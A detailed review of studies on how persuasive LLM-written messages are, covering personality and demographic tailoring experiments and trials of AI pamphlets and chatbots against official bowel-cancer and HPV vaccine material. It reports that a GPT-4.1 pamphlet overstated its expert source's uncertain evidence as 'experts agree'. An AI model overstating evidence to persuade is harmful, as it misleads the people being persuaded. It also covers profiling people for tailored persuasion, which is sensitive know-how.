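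This supports the later result less strongly than it appears to, because Huang and Wang studied AI as a communicator, in roles such as virtual assistant, robot journalist and AI doctor. An experiment on that question can give all participants the same words and tell half the participants that the speaker is a machine. Any difference then comes from what people think of machines, not from how well an LLM writes. Hölbling and colleagues included only studies that compared messages produced by an LLM with messages produced by people.

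The two effects can also work against each other. An LLM might write a better vaccine message than a doctor and still persuade fewer patients if they distrust advice from a computer. Huang and Wang's analysis came out in August 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, so few of its experiments can have tested similar LLMs. Its weaker result for intentions is therefore poor evidence that an LLM's message, sent under a health agency's name, would persuade fewer people to plan a vaccination than a human-written one.

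## Messages tailored to the reader

Hölbling and colleagues point out that most experiments on LLM persuasion use messages that aren't tailored to the reader. But an LLM can write a separate message for each reader at almost no cost, which a health agency's staff could not do. Tailoring might therefore give AI an advantage that these experiments miss.

Nearly all the studies of tailoring compare tailored AI text with other AI text, so they can show whether tailoring makes an AI message more persuasive, but not whether AI persuades better than a human writer.

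### How tailoring works

The sender first has to learn something about the reader, either from a questionnaire or by using software to estimate the reader's traits from Facebook likes, card spending or old posts. Researchers used old posts in a covert experiment on Reddit. The sender then adds the trait to the prompt and sends the reader the resulting text.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, used very short prompts. For a generic advert, they told ChatGPT to "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". For some readers, they added that the advert was for a person low in conscientiousness, the trait of being organised and careful, and told the model not to mention personality. The generic advert featured charming streets, Italian food and the Colosseum, while the one for less conscientious readers included the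 line "Sleep in and let yourself be guided by the whims of the moment".

According to *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, matching a message to people's traits can make it seem more relevant to them. But tailoring can only help if different people respond best to different messages, and Salvi and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how often this happens.

Suppose that half of the parents in a town find vaccination inconvenient and the other half worry about side effects. A message about clinic hours raises intentions by 6 points in the first half and 2 in the second, and a message about safety does the reverse. Sending everyone the same one of these messages gains 4 points on average, while sending each parent the right one gains 6. If the sender identifies a parent's concern correctly with probability $p$, the average gain is

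$$6p + 2(1-p) = 2 + 4p.$$

If a generic message covering both concerns gains 5 points with everybody, tailoring beats it only when $p$ is above 0.75. A good generic message is therefore hard to improve on, especially when information about readers is unreliable.

### Adverts matched to personality and values

Matz and colleagues report four studies with 1,788 participants, although the 297 people in the last study had already taken part in an earlier one. All the messages came from GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

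Most of the messages targeted personality traits, such as openness (curiosity about new experiences) and extraversion. The exercise messages targeted regulatory focus, which is whether a person is driven more by achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones. The climate appeals targeted moral values such as fairness and loyalty.

The table gives standardised effects. In Studies 1 to 3, these are roughly how much more people favoured a matching message for each standard deviation higher they scored on the trait. In Study 4, they are the difference between tailored and generic adverts. Results marked "ns" are not statistically significant.

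| Study | People | Messages | Ratings | Stated spending or giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 120 | iPhone adverts | Openness 0.36, conscientiousness 0.29, extraversion 0.40, agreeableness −0.17 (ns) | Not measured |
| 1b | 471 | iPhone adverts | Openness 0.16, conscientiousness 0.20, extraversion 0.29, agreeableness 0.00 (ns) | Not measured |
| 2 | 192 | Nike adverts | Openness 0.19, extraversion 0.19, conscientiousness 0.08 (ns), agreeableness 0.00 (ns) | Not measured |
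| 2 | 192 | Exercise messages | Regulatory focus 0.12 (ns) | Not measured |
| 2 | 192 | Climate appeals | Fairness 0.25, authority 0.22, loyalty 0.17, care and purity near zero (ns) | Not measured |
| 3a | 192 | iPhone adverts | Openness 0.24, extraversion 0.35 | Openness 0.15 (ns), extraversion 0.26 |
| 3b | 196 | Climate speeches | Political ideology 0.18 | Political ideology 0.24 |
| 3c | 320 | iPhone adverts, climate speeches | Extraversion 0.25, political ideology 0.23 | Extraversion 0.04 (ns), political ideology 0.08 (ns) |
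| 4 | 297 | Rome and Nike adverts | Rome 0.31, Nike 0.12 (ns) | Rome 0.24, Nike 0.17 (ns) |

The researchers counted 30 of their 33 tests as going in the expected direction and 20 as significant. Neither agreeableness nor the exercise messages, the only ones about health, produced a significant effect.

Most of these outcomes are ratings. Willingness to pay comes closer to behaviour, but people only stated what they would pay for a phone, trainers or a trip, or give to a politician's campaign. In Study 3a, when an iPhone advert targeted extraverts, people said they would pay $33 more for each standard deviation higher they scored on extraversion. In Study 3c, each person saw only one version of each message, as they would in real life. Matching still raised ratings, but its effect on stated spending was close to zero.

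Matz and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in Studies 1 to 3, which compared messages written for different kinds of people but included no generic message. If extraverts prefer the advert written for extraverts to the one written for introverts, the first may have attracted them or the second may have put them off. The difference matters to an advertiser who could send everyone a generic advert instead.

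Only Study 4 included generic adverts. Based on the first advert each person saw, people would pay $117 more for the Rome trip after a tailored advert than after a generic one (95% confidence interval about $5 to $230). Everyone then saw the other version, and comparing each person's two answers gives a smaller but more precise estimate of $58 (about $23 to $94). Both intervals were calculated from the published results. For the trainers, tailoring added $2, which could easily be due to chance.

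Matz and colleagues did not test any human-written adverts. They think LLMs could do better than lay people, who tend to write what they would find persuasive themselves, but might do worse than professional marketers.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found smaller effects on ratings of political adverts. They matched on openness alone, measuring the mismatch between reader $i$ and advert $j$ as

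$$\left| z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j) \right|,$$

where $z$ is a score in standard deviations from the average. An advert's openness score is a computer model's estimate of how much the advert appeals to open people.

In two studies, with 440 and 804 people in the UK, participants rated ten real Facebook adverts on a five-point scale. Each standard deviation of mismatch between an advert and the reader's openness lowered ratings by 0.07 in one study and 0.08 in the other. Two more studies, each with about 800 people, used adverts that GPT-3 or ChatGPT had rewritten once for open readers and once for less open ones. Mismatch lowered ratings by 0.03 with ChatGPT's versions and by 0.01 with GPT-3's, though the GPT-3 result was just short of statistical significance. The effect may have been larger for the real adverts because they differed in subject as well as wording, and open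 people may have liked some of the causes better.

Simchon and colleagues argue that small effects matter in close elections. They estimate that perfect matching would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000 than a typical match would. But they counted people as persuaded if they rated an advert's persuasiveness above the midpoint of the scale, and someone can find an advert fairly persuasive without changing their vote.

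### Tests against a generic message

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) measured opinions and included a generic message and a control group. They asked 8,587 people in the United States for ten facts about themselves, including age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote a message of about 200 words on one of four issues while the person waited.

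The prompt contained one to nine accurate facts about the person for some people, and false facts or none for others. When the prompt included facts, the researchers told GPT-4 to tailor its arguments, tone and style to the person without revealing that it knew anything about them. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinions compared with no message.

| Issue | Generic | Tailored | Falsely tailored |
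|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

Tailored messages were slightly less persuasive than generic ones on average, but the difference was not significant. The interval for the difference runs from 3.6 points worse to 0.8 points better (calculated from the published results), so this kind of tailoring is unlikely to have a large benefit. On China and NATO, the tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones.

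The NATO results also show why the choice of comparison matters. Correctly tailored messages moved opinions by 5.6 points and falsely tailored ones by 1.0, but the generic message moved them more than either. Comparing only the two tailored versions would have made tailoring look very effective.

Giving GPT-4 more facts did not help much either. Each additional fact added an estimated 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. Readers noticed the tailoring only slightly. They were 4.3 points more likely to say that a tailored message would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to them than to say this of a generic message.

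Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what these groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. Another possibility is that the best arguments for a policy are much the same for everyone.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, reached a similar result and also tested conversation. In May 2024, 1,862 people in the United States took part in an experiment on immigration and 1,819 in one on how schools handle controversial topics. GPT-4 argued against the views people had given at the start, using one of four methods:

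- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it offered no arguments and drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds.

Most of the methods moved opinions by about the same amount, between 2.5 and 4 percentage points, although the researchers had expected them to become more effective in that order. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. Results were similar when the researchers asked whether people would vote for a candidate who shared the AI's position.

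This result may still be consistent with the larger UK experiments, where conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a single message did. On a 3-point effect, a gain that size would be only 1.2 to 1.6 points, and Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5. Their conversations were also short. Their results rule out a large benefit from conversation or tailoring in these settings, but not a modest one.

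### Donation appeals with real money

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) varied both the tailoring of messages and whether AI or a person wrote them. They ran two experiments in the United States, with 658 and 642 people. Each person read six social media posts of up to 280 characters, presented as coming from six real cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three included one generic post, one tailored to the reader and one tailored to someone quite different.

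The tailoring used age group, sex, politics and religiosity, which together made 24 types of reader. For example, a religious, right-wing man over 55 who got a falsely tailored post would see one meant for a non-religious, left-wing woman under 35. Readers did not know who had written the posts or that any were tailored.

The human writers in the first experiment were 16 graduates and postgraduates trained in behavioural science. For the second, the researchers recruited 164 members of the public and tried to give them every advantage. Those writing tailored posts wrote for people like themselves, so any tendency to write what they would find persuasive became a strength. The writers of the ten most successful posts each won $10. The AI posts were the same in both experiments.

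Each reader had a real bonus of 10 cents to keep or divide among the charities. In the first experiment, readers gave an average of 14.2% of the bonus per AI post and 12.7% per human post. In the second, the figures were 13.3% and 10.5%. Both differences are statistically significant, but they amount to 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post. Readers also rated the AI posts as more persuasive, by 0.25 and 0.35 points on a seven-point scale.

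Tailoring had less consistent effects. In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, though they did better than falsely tailored ones in an analysis of how donors divided their gifts. In the second, tailored posts raised more than either generic or falsely tailored ones. The table shows the second experiment's results.

| | Generic | Tailored | Falsely tailored |
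|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus, all posts | 11.1% | 13.7% | 11.0% |
| Rating, AI posts | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| Rating, human posts | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

Tailoring increased donations, but readers did not rate the tailored posts as significantly more persuasive, so ratings alone would not have shown the effect on behaviour. The increase is clear only when the AI and human posts are pooled. For the AI posts alone, the difference in donations between tailored and generic posts just missed statistical significance.

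Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better in the second experiment because the human writers knew their audience. That cannot explain the results for the AI posts, which had not changed between experiments. Chance is a plausible alternative, partly because the AI wrote only 12 generic posts, two for each charity, compared with 288 tailored ones. A few weak generic posts could have made tailoring look better than it was.

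The researchers also gave people a small sum of money and measured how they divided it, with all six appeals side by side on one page. The AI posts attracted a larger share of the money, but it is unknown whether they increased the total, because money given to one charity was no longer available for another and no control group chose without reading the posts. The researchers also did not test posts by professional fundraisers, whom a large charity might well employ.

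Still, this is some of the best evidence that AI can write more persuasive short messages than people can. The outcome involved real money, and the researchers used hundreds of posts and showed readers a random draft instead of the best one. The AI posts were more persuasive than those by either trained writers or the public. Length does not explain the result, since the AI posts were slightly shorter than the trained writers' posts and slightly longer than the public's.

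### Why the findings conflict

Teeny and Matz, who had both worked on the iPhone and Rome adverts, sort studies in *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* (2026) by the source and type of personal information, the complexity of the tailoring and how the message reaches people. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), Teeny suggests that demographic facts may be too broad to be very useful. For example, an advert for a fantasy film aimed at science fiction fans would reach some people who dislike dragons and elves.

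Teeny and Matz had made a similar criticism of the GPT-4 experiment in 2024, arguing that tailoring messages to simple demographic facts was bound to produce a weak result. Hackenburg and Margetts answer in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that party, race, age and gender strongly shape political opinions, and that real campaigns have these facts about voters but rarely have personality scores. They also point out that they measured changes in opinion, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cite. They agree that richer data or better methods might make tailoring work.

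The kind of information used to tailor messages can explain only part of the disagreement. Two of the climate experiments by Matz and colleagues matched speeches to people's political ideology, which GPT-4 could also use in the experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts. The donation study found that tailoring to demographic facts, politics and religiosity helped in one of its experiments.

The studies also differ in what they compared and measured, as the table shows.

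| Study | Information used | Main comparison | Outcome | Benefit of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Studies 1–3 | Personality, values, ideology | Text for other kinds of people | Ratings, stated spending | Usually for ratings, mixed for spending |
| Matz and colleagues, Study 4 | Personality | Generic text | Ratings, stated spending | For Rome, not for trainers |
| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Less well-matched text | Ratings | Small |
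| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics, politics | Generic text | Opinions | None found |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, political views | Generic text | Opinions, voting intention | None found |
| Caffier and colleagues | Demographics, politics, religiosity | Generic and falsely tailored text | Ratings, real donations | Over generic text, for donations in one of two experiments |

The studies most favourable to tailoring tailored messages to personality or values, but they relied mainly on ratings and often had no generic message for comparison. The studies that found no benefit tailored messages to demographics and politics, measured opinions and compared tailored messages with generic ones. These studies alone don't show which of these differences matters most. An experiment could separate them by randomly giving people a generic message, one tailored to their demographics or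 one tailored to their personality, then comparing their opinions with those of a control group.

How the model uses the information matters too. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it tended to write a separate sentence for each instead of blending them into a single appeal. That may also be why extra facts about the reader did little to make GPT-4's messages more persuasive. Newer models may combine traits better, but more personal detail can make a message feel intrusive.

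The evidence from conversations is no clearer. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues did not establish that giving GPT-4 personal facts about its opponents made it more persuasive. Wei and colleagues cite experiments on charitable giving in which changing a chatbot's emotional language or apparent personality affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

### Tailored health messages before LLMs

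Researchers were tailoring messages long before LLMs, usually by writing several versions and setting rules for who received which. Simchon and colleagues cite a 2022 review of 702 experimental tests of matching messages to people's motivations, which found an average correlation of 0.17 between matching and persuasion (equivalent to a $d$ of about 0.35 if the groups are equal in size). The review was not limited to health. Matz and colleagues note that research on matching has often not shown how matched messages compare with neutral ones, so the benefit over a good generic leaflet could be smaller.

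Matz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that health messages work better when they match a person's regulatory focus. For example, a writer encouraging exercise might promise more energy to people who focus on gains and warn people who focus on prevention about illness. Matz and colleagues' own exercise messages, written by ChatGPT, had an estimated effect of 0.12, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.27. That interval is compatible with both no effect and the review's average of 0.17.

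A health service can also tailor messages to facts that bear more directly on the decision than personality does. If a parent reports worrying about side effects, the message can address that worry. None of the experiments above tested this kind of tailoring, so their weak results for demographics do not rule out that it works. A trial of a tailored message about bowel cancer comes closer, because it compared the AI's text with official health material.

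## Trials against official health materials

A health service considering AI needs to know whether it would do better than the leaflets and web pages the service already has. Three trials from 2025 tested this, with people's intentions as the main outcome. In one, AI did better than expert-written text at increasing intentions to take a stool test for bowel cancer, but not to have a colonoscopy. In the other two, on the HPV vaccine, no chatbot did significantly better than government material, and one did worse.

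### A tailored pamphlet about bowel cancer

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent*, studied 915 US adults aged 45 to 75 who had never been screened for bowel cancer, or weren't sure. The two main ways to screen are a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and a stool test, which people can do at home. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions:

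- a 642-word page for patients from the medical journal *JAMA*, which summarised US expert recommendations on screening
- a pamphlet that GPT-4.1 wrote for that person, with instructions to make it 642 words long
- a conversation with GPT-4.1, which had instructions to use motivational interviewing
- a 642-word story about a cat and a dog in a storm, which served as the control.

Everyone had to spend at least three minutes reading or chatting. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to have each test within 12 months. The table shows how many points higher each group's intentions were than the control group's, after adjusting for the answers they gave beforehand.

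| | Expert text | AI pamphlet | AI conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stool test | 7.5 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Colonoscopy | 5.3 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Average time spent | 217 seconds | 213 seconds | 393 seconds |

For stool tests, the AI pamphlet's lead over the expert text was 5.3 points (95% confidence interval about 1.2 to 9.4), or 0.25 standard deviations. The two texts had almost the same length and reading time, so neither can explain the lead. The size of the lead depends a little on the method of analysis, because the expert-text group happened to start with weaker intentions (27.8, against 34.1 for the pamphlet group). Comparing each group's average change without adjusting for these starting scores reduces the lead to 4.2 points, with an interval that just reaches zero.

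The researchers suggest that AI may persuade best when a decision is unfamiliar and easy to act on. Fewer people know about stool tests, whereas many already have firm views about colonoscopies. Another possible reason is that the AI pamphlets promoted stool tests more than the *JAMA* page, which described each kind of test neutrally. In a content analysis, GPT-4.1 rated the pamphlets as moderately stressing how easy stool tests are and that people could choose a less invasive option.

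### What the pamphlet had that the expert text lacked

The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the full text of the *JAMA* page, along with the reader's age, gender, education, politics, type of community, health and last visit to a doctor. They told it to write a persuasive message without false information. The *JAMA* page, which was the same for everyone, set out the benefits and harms of screening to help patients understand the recommendations.

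Unlike the expert text, the AI pamphlet was tailored and written to persuade. The trial can't separate the effects of these two differences because no one read a generic AI pamphlet. It also didn't test a persuasive pamphlet by a human writer, so it can't show whether AI writes better than people. Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit from tailoring political messages to demographic facts, so the persuasive purpose may have mattered more than the tailoring, but that is a guess.

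For example, GPT-4.1's pamphlet for a conservative man of 48 had a section headed "Conservative Values: Self-Reliance and Protecting What Matters Most", which presented screening as a way to protect faith, family and freedom. The pamphlet was also less cautious than its source. According to the *JAMA* page, computer simulations suggest that starting at 45 instead of 50 may help some people live longer, and experts have only moderate certainty about the benefit at ages 45 to 49. GPT-4.1 turned this into "experts agree: getting screened beginning at 45 could help save even more lives".

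Two clinicians checked 50 of the pamphlets between them and judged them all accurate and appropriate. This is reassuring, but with only 50 checked, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers suggest writing a set of pamphlets for common types of reader and checking each one before use, and a health service could avoid that risk by doing so.

### One message or a conversation

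The AI conversation raised stool-test intentions by 0.9 points more than the AI pamphlet and colonoscopy intentions by 1.3 points less. Both differences could easily be due to chance. This does not mean that the two formats work equally well. To show that, researchers first choose the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, then check whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within it. Sehgal and colleagues chose 0.2 standard deviations, which is 4.3 points for stool tests and 3.4 for colonoscopy. The intervals were

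$$-3.1 \text{ to } 4.8 \text{ (stool test)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -4.5 \text{ to } 1.9 \text{ (colonoscopy)},$$

so each went past the limit on one side. The conversation might be somewhat better than the pamphlet for stool tests, and somewhat worse for colonoscopy.

A health service might still prefer the pamphlet, because it took people three minutes less and staff can check it before anyone reads it. The chatbot may also have done motivational interviewing poorly, since it gave information in 65% of its turns but asked people to consider another perspective in only about 1%.

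### Chatbots against government pages on the HPV vaccine

The *JAMA* page was a neutral summary, but many official vaccine pages openly encourage vaccination. *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot conversations with pages of this kind. *JAMA Network Open* published the trial in June 2026 as *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*.

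The 1,297 parents lived in the United States, the UK or Canada and had a child who was old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as they knew, had not had it. On average, they put their chance of having the child vaccinated within a year at 27 out of 100. About a week later, one group went straight to the final questions. A second group spent at least three minutes reading 589 to 680 words from their own country's health authorities. US parents, for example, read on the CDC pages that "HPV vaccination is cancer prevention" and that the vaccine had a reassuring safety record.

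The other two groups chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. One version wrote in its usual style, while the other kept its replies to three sentences. Both had instructions to persuade and received the parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Side effects were among the highest-rated reasons. Tailoring to a parent's reason should be more useful than tailoring to age or politics, because it gives the chatbot a specific objection to answer.

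The table shows how many points higher parents' intentions were than in the group with no message, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Official text | Usual chatbot | Short-reply chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) |
| Same, as $d$ | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| After 15 days | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) |
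| After 45 days | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) | 3.7 (−0.05 to 7.5) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |
| Same, as $d$ | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

Immediately afterwards, the usual chatbot was 1.4 points behind the official text, with an interval from 5.9 behind to 3.2 ahead. The trial therefore rules out a large advantage for this chatbot, but not a small one. The short-reply chatbot was 5.1 points behind, which was statistically significant. One reason may be that it gave parents less information, averaging 373 words against 821 for the usual chatbot. In the UK political experiments, chatbots persuaded more when they made more checkable claims.

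Parents rated the usual chatbot as more empathetic than the official text, but this did not make it more persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, intentions were higher after conversations that included more evidence and mentioned trusted experts more, and lower after those that expressed more personal empathy. The chatbot may have offered more empathy to parents who were more worried, so this does not show that empathy lowered intentions.

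### What remained after 45 days

Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation* reports that the chatbots' effect faded while the official material's effect held, which overstates how clear the difference was. The official text still had an effect after 45 days, but it had fallen by more than half, from 13.5 points to 5.9. The usual chatbot's remaining effect, 3.7 points, narrowly missed statistical significance. Compared directly at 45 days, the usual chatbot was 2.2 points behind the official text and the short-reply chatbot was 2.9 points behind, and chance could explain both gaps. The trial therefore does not show that the official text's effect lasted better than the chatbots' did.

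The standardised effects exaggerate the fading. The official text's $d$ fell from 0.53 to 0.17 partly because the researchers divided by a larger standard deviation at 45 days (about 35 points instead of 25). The spread probably widened partly because they gave a score of 100 to the 82 parents who said by then that their child had been vaccinated. Without these parents, the official text's effect was 4.1 points and still significant, while the usual chatbot's fell to 1.5 points.

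No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the group with no message. At 45 days, the odds of vaccination were 57% higher with the official text (interval from about 18% lower to three times as high) and 72% higher with the usual chatbot (interval from 11% lower to 3.3 times as high). With so few vaccinations, the trial could have missed a worthwhile increase from either. Forty-five days is also a short time to book and attend an appointment.

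### Parents who left the chat

About 19% of the parents in each chatbot group did not answer the main question straight afterwards, compared with 13% in the official-text group and 10% in the group with no message. Most of the extra non-response in the chatbot groups came from parents who opened the survey but did not finish it. This happened with 39 parents in the usual chatbot group and 33 in the short-reply group, compared with nine in the official-text group. Some may have disliked the conversation, and others may have had technical trouble, since the instructions warned that a reply could take up to 30 seconds.

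Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. If the parents most opposed to vaccines give up on a chatbot, those who stay will look easier to persuade than the original group was. The parents who did not answer had been slightly more hesitant about vaccines in the first survey.

To deal with this, Sehgal and colleagues kept all 1,297 parents in the analysis and estimated the missing answers from those of similar parents. This works if a parent who left the chat would have answered much like a similar parent who stayed. It may be too generous to the chatbots, because somebody who left early saw less of the argument. As a rough check, suppose that the parents who did not answer gained nothing. The effect across everyone assigned to each group would then be

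$$13.5 \times \frac{283}{325} = 11.7 \text{ (official text)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 12.1 \times \frac{262}{324} = 9.8 \text{ (usual chatbot)}.$$

The chatbot's deficit would grow from 1.4 points to about 2. Dropout of this kind makes the chatbots look more persuasive than they are, so correcting for it is unlikely to reveal a large advantage for them. A health service would also care about the dropout itself, since a chatbot can't persuade parents who leave.

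### A larger trial with a CDC brochure

Xu and colleagues, in *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, ran a much larger trial in October 2025. The 7,368 American participants either had an eligible, unvaccinated child or did not yet have children, and all had an intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100. Each participant chatted with GPT-4 Turbo about the HPV vaccine, read a CDC brochure about it, or chatted with the AI about something unrelated.

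Compared with the unrelated chat, the chatbot conversation about the vaccine raised intentions to vaccinate by 9.7 points for sons and 7.7 for daughters, while the brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5. The chatbot's advantage over the brochure was 1.7 points for sons (interval about −1.3 to 4.7) and 2.2 for daughters (about −0.6 to 5.0), and neither difference was statistically significant. The intervals were calculated from the published p-values. Dropout was similar with the brochure (14.2%) and the chatbot (11.9%), so it is less of a concern when comparing the two.

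According to Sehgal and colleagues, an earlier version of the research found that the chatbot raised parents' intentions more than a CDC brochure did, but parents also spent much longer with the chatbot. A trial with thousands of people has since found no significant difference, so the earlier result is a poor basis for claiming that AI persuades better than CDC materials.

A rough average of the two HPV trials, weighted by precision, puts chatbots about 1 point ahead of official text, with an interval from 1.4 points behind to 3.5 points ahead. The average combines the result for the usual chatbot in the smaller trial with the mean result for sons and daughters in the larger one. The trials had different participants and official texts, so the average is only a guide, but it suggests that any advantage for these chatbots was small.

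Xu and colleagues also found that the chatbot was significantly more likely than the brochure to raise someone's intention by more than 30 points. This can happen even when the average increases are similar. If a brochure raised everyone's intention by 8 points, and a chatbot raised one person in five's by 40 and didn't change the others', both would average 8. The chatbot might then lead to more vaccinations, because a parent who moves from 30 to 70 is probably more likely to act than one who moves from 30 to 38. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so another trial needs to confirm it.

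### Time, the comparison text and follow-up

In the smaller HPV trial, the usual chatbot showed a gain of 12 points over no message but no detectable advantage over the official text. Sharath Chandra Guntuku, the trial's senior author, told Penn Engineering that "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." The same caution applies to a Chinese school trial, *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, which compared its chatbot with usual care.

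The persuasiveness of the official text may also matter. AI had no significant lead in either HPV trial, where the official material argued for vaccination, but it led on one of two outcomes in the bowel cancer trial, which used a neutral summary. The trials also covered different topics, so the comparison text may not explain the difference in results. Researchers could test this by asking health writers to turn the *JAMA* page into a persuasive pamphlet and comparing it with GPT-4.1's.

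Differences in time spent are harder to control for. People who spend longer with a chatbot see more arguments, so a chatbot may outperform a brochure because of the extra time and not because it is better written. Setting a minimum time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because people can stay longer. Parents spent 69 seconds more with the usual chatbot than with the official text, and people in the bowel cancer trial spent three minutes more in conversation than with the pamphlet. The longer conversations had no detectable advantage in either case.

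Adjusting the results for time would not solve the problem, because people already interested in a vaccine may read for longer. Comparing long and short readers would therefore mix the effect of the text with the effect of that interest. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to different lengths of reading and conversation.

Outside a trial, people also don't spend equal time on each format. Parents may rarely spend three minutes on a government web page unless they are paid to, and Sehgal and colleagues acknowledge that requiring a minimum time may make fixed text look more effective than it is in practice. If a chatbot holds people's attention for longer, that is a real advantage for a health service, though it is weak evidence of better writing. But many people may never start a conversation with a chatbot, and neither HPV trial measured this because both assigned people to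 one.

A message's lead over another can fade with time, as can its overall effect. Neither the bowel cancer trial nor the larger HPV trial reported intentions at a later date. In the smaller HPV trial, between 31% and 44% of the immediate effects remained after 45 days. If the AI pamphlet's 5.3-point lead on stool tests faded at the same rate, about 2 points would be left, too few for a trial of that size to detect.

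Newer models have since replaced GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. More recent models were more persuasive than expert debaters in longer political conversations, so a current chatbot might do better against official health text than those three did.

### Official text as a moving benchmark

Official material also changes. The smaller HPV trial used CDC pages from 2024, where US parents read that most children need only two doses if they start before age 15. UK parents read on the National Health Service page that people under 25 usually have one. In January 2026 the CDC announced that it would recommend one dose instead of two. In November 2025 it had changed its page on autism and vaccines to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence.

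Results against the CDC's 2024 pages, or against its 2021 posts in the GPT-3 comparison, may not apply to the agency's later material. If the new text leaves parents less sure about vaccines, a chatbot could outperform it without becoming more persuasive itself. Future trials could test AI against both an older official text and the current one to see whether a change in AI's lead comes from the AI or from the agency. Other countries' material provides another check. A third of the parents in the smaller HPV trial lived in the UK, and the researchers found no significant difference in results between countries.

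Trust in the source can change how persuasive a message is, even if the wording stays the same. Given the loss of trust among paediatricians that Brown reported, parents who see the CDC's logo may now give the same sentences less weight than they would have a few years ago. Trials that hide the source don't measure this effect. In the bowel cancer trial, for example, readers of the *JAMA* page did not know where it came from.

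That trial does offer a hint about who might respond better to a chatbot. The AI conversation raised stool-test intentions by about 22 points among people who rated their trust in the CDC at 2, but by only 6 among those who rated it at 5 (calculated from the published model). The expert text tended the other way, raising intentions by about 5 points in the lower-trust group and 10 in the higher-trust group, although that difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested a dozen characteristics this way, so the chatbot finding also needs confirmation.

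Falling trust in the CDC will not necessarily help chatbots persuade people, because they often rely on the agency's authority. When one parent in the smaller HPV trial asked about side effects, GPT-4o replied that health organisations including the CDC consider the vaccine safe. A parent who no longer trusts the CDC may find that answer less reassuring, and a chatbot that looks up the agency's current pages may answer differently.

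## Trials that measured vaccination and other health behaviour

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have tested a single AI-written health message by checking recipients' health records to see whether they acted on it. The closest is the bowel cancer trial by Sehgal and colleagues, which measured only intentions. The studies of LLMs that measured health behaviour tested chatbots, and the largest took place in Chinese schools.

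### A vaccine chatbot for parents in 180 school classes

In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (2025), Hou, Wu and colleagues studied parents of girls aged about 12 to 15 in Shanghai and Anhui Province. Families had to pay for the HPV vaccine themselves. A Chinese-made vaccine cost about $48 a dose. The imported one that most parents preferred cost $183, and they often had to wait six months or more for it.

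The researchers randomly assigned whole classes instead of individual parents. In 90 classes, parents could use the chatbot for two weeks and received a link to it every four days. In the other 90, parents received only the usual local vaccine promotion. The trial excluded girls who were already vaccinated or had booked an appointment.

The chatbot used GPT-4 and based its answers on information retrieved from a database of material from Chinese health authorities, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Parents could choose an "expert", who gave detailed answers with references, or a warmer "nurse". Most logged in only once or twice, for about three minutes at a time. Nearly nine in ten users asked about safety and side effects.

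| | Chatbot | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Parents analysed | 1,294 | 1,377 |
| Daughter vaccinated or booked | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Booked only | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| Vaccinated | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Parent consulted a health professional about it | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| Willing to vaccinate, before | 74.3% | 72.1% |
| Willing to vaccinate, after | 70.9% | 68.1% |

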